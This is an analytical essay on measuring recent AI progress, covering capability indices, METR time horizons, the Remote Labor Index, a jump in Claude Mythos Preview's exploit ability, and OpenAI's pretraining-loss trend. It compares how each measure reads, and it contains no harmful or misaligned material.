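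These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, so an error of three points in either direction would not be surprising. The index also has no natural unit. Its scale comes from a statistical model of many tests, so a rise from 160 to 170 may not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140.

A change in the industry's trend can come from one company. nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. On this reading, the same speed-up happened at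 two companies at different times, and no general law of scale changed in either year.

Epoch AI examined whether progress had accelerated on four measures. Three showed an acceleration at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth was WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of setting. If so, the faster progress depends on what developers train for and does not extend evenly to all of a model's abilities.

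### Freelance projects and longer tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

Progress has been faster since September in both percentage points and odds, but how much faster depends heavily on which measure is used. The best score rose by about 18 percentage points in the roughly ten months up to Astra's release, then by another 20 in just over two months, about five times as fast. The odds rose tenfold in the first period and 2.6-fold in the second, which is only about twice as fast per month. A project also counts only if the whole result is good enough, so gradual improvement in the parts could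 produce a rapid rise in the score, such as the last doubling.

The evaluation group METR tracks a time horizon like the one Ward and colleagues used, but for software tasks and with written reasoning allowed. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update, in which the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or grew roughly tenfold a year. METR had already suspected a speed-up, but at first it had only six data points.

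This is a change in slope, which fairly ordinary improvements can produce. In the formula of Sinha and colleagues, halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete. If the error rate halves every 3.5 months, the horizon therefore doubles about every 3.5 months without any new mechanism. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that test collections contain few very long tasks, and the human times for these are often estimates.

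### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The model was a good test case because Anthropic itself was treating it as a break with the past. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

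Seven months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. That threshold came from a study of ships, bridges and other technologies that mostly improve slowly, so it may be too strict for a field in which the best model changes every couple of months. One release left defenders who had planned for the old trend with seven months less to prepare. The finding also shows that a jump can be narrow, since only one of two closely related skills, finding flaws and exploiting them, clearly jumped.

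The evidence on general ability was thinner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asked whether Mythos broke with the faster trend that began in 2024, before Epoch had published an official score for the model. He also considered a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers at AI companies build better AI. He thought it had made the researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

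METR later tracked Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, on a variant of Epoch's index. It found recent progress of about 29 points a year and argued that Mythos was not a one-off jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. So the published points fit either a steeper trend alone or a jump followed by a milder speed-up.

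One record-breaking score isn't enough to tell a jump from a faster trend. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model scores five points above the trend line. If that was a single jump, later models will stay about five points above the old line. If the rate has doubled instead, they will be 14 points above it after a year. With an uncertainty of around three points on each score, the two cases are hard to tell apart for the first several months. Their expected scores are equal at about four months, when a doubled rate would also have added five points.

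### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss is another measure of progress over the same period, and it doesn't depend on the choice of tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed collection of the company's own code that the models did not see in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use the natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

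Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. The fit leaves out an unreleased model that OpenAI included in its chart.

In the nine months after the bend, the fitted loss fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By that measure, OpenAI is over four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, a far larger lead than any on the capability index. Cotra and Denain found a much faster trend, but this doesn't establish a jump, because the gain is spread across several models and fitting a line with a bend assumes there was no jump.

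Loss did not really decline steadily in the earlier period either. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three years at a rate of 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is less than three times that.

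This makes a less dramatic explanation plausible. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied the accumulated research all at once, with much more computing power available. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the fast decline should slow once the company has caught up, though it could continue if AI is now speeding up research on pretraining.

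Some of the pattern may come from how progress was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, so the plateau could hide real progress. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that its collection of test code is small.

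### What loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss, or perplexity, to set common limits on their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's loss curve and some objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but says it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's objections to a limit on pretraining: it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could find better ways to train models in the meantime.

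Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so it can miss large gains in ability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (129 and 147 on Epoch's own list). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, a difference of about 20 points is almost a year and a half of progress.

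Ivanov estimated this gap more generally in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

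Comparing loss with capability scores can partly separate the network's contribution from that of the loops around it. Pachocki notes that writing a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, and pretraining loss is measured without tools. A fall in loss must therefore come from the network itself, including any loop inside it, and the way it was pretrained. A gain in ability at equal loss comes from later training or from loops through text and the outside world. By this test, OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came mostly from later training or these outer loops. Since early 2026, improvements in the pretrained network have contributed as well.

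### Changes that arrive together

The causes of improvement are not separated within the network, where a lower loss could come from more parameters, more or better text, a better training method, or layers that run more than once. Epoch AI describes a similar difficulty in explaining the acceleration of 2024, when developers began, within a few months, to use more compute per answer, train more heavily with reinforcement learning, and have models write out their reasoning.

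Training compute is not a reliable guide to a model's other properties. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that people tend to overestimate the figure, and that it holds even for models that advanced the frontier. The same article describes three unreleased models on Anthropic's loss curve. The newest, from November, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, but outsiders cannot tell what caused the improvement.

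If Astra contains a loop, OpenAI could answer part of the question without revealing the model's design. It could publish ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same network at different recurrence counts, using the same agent program each time. Thinking Machines published scores at different recurrence counts on other tests for its variable-loop model. Comparing Astra with an unlooped model trained on the same data would show what the loop contributed to learning.
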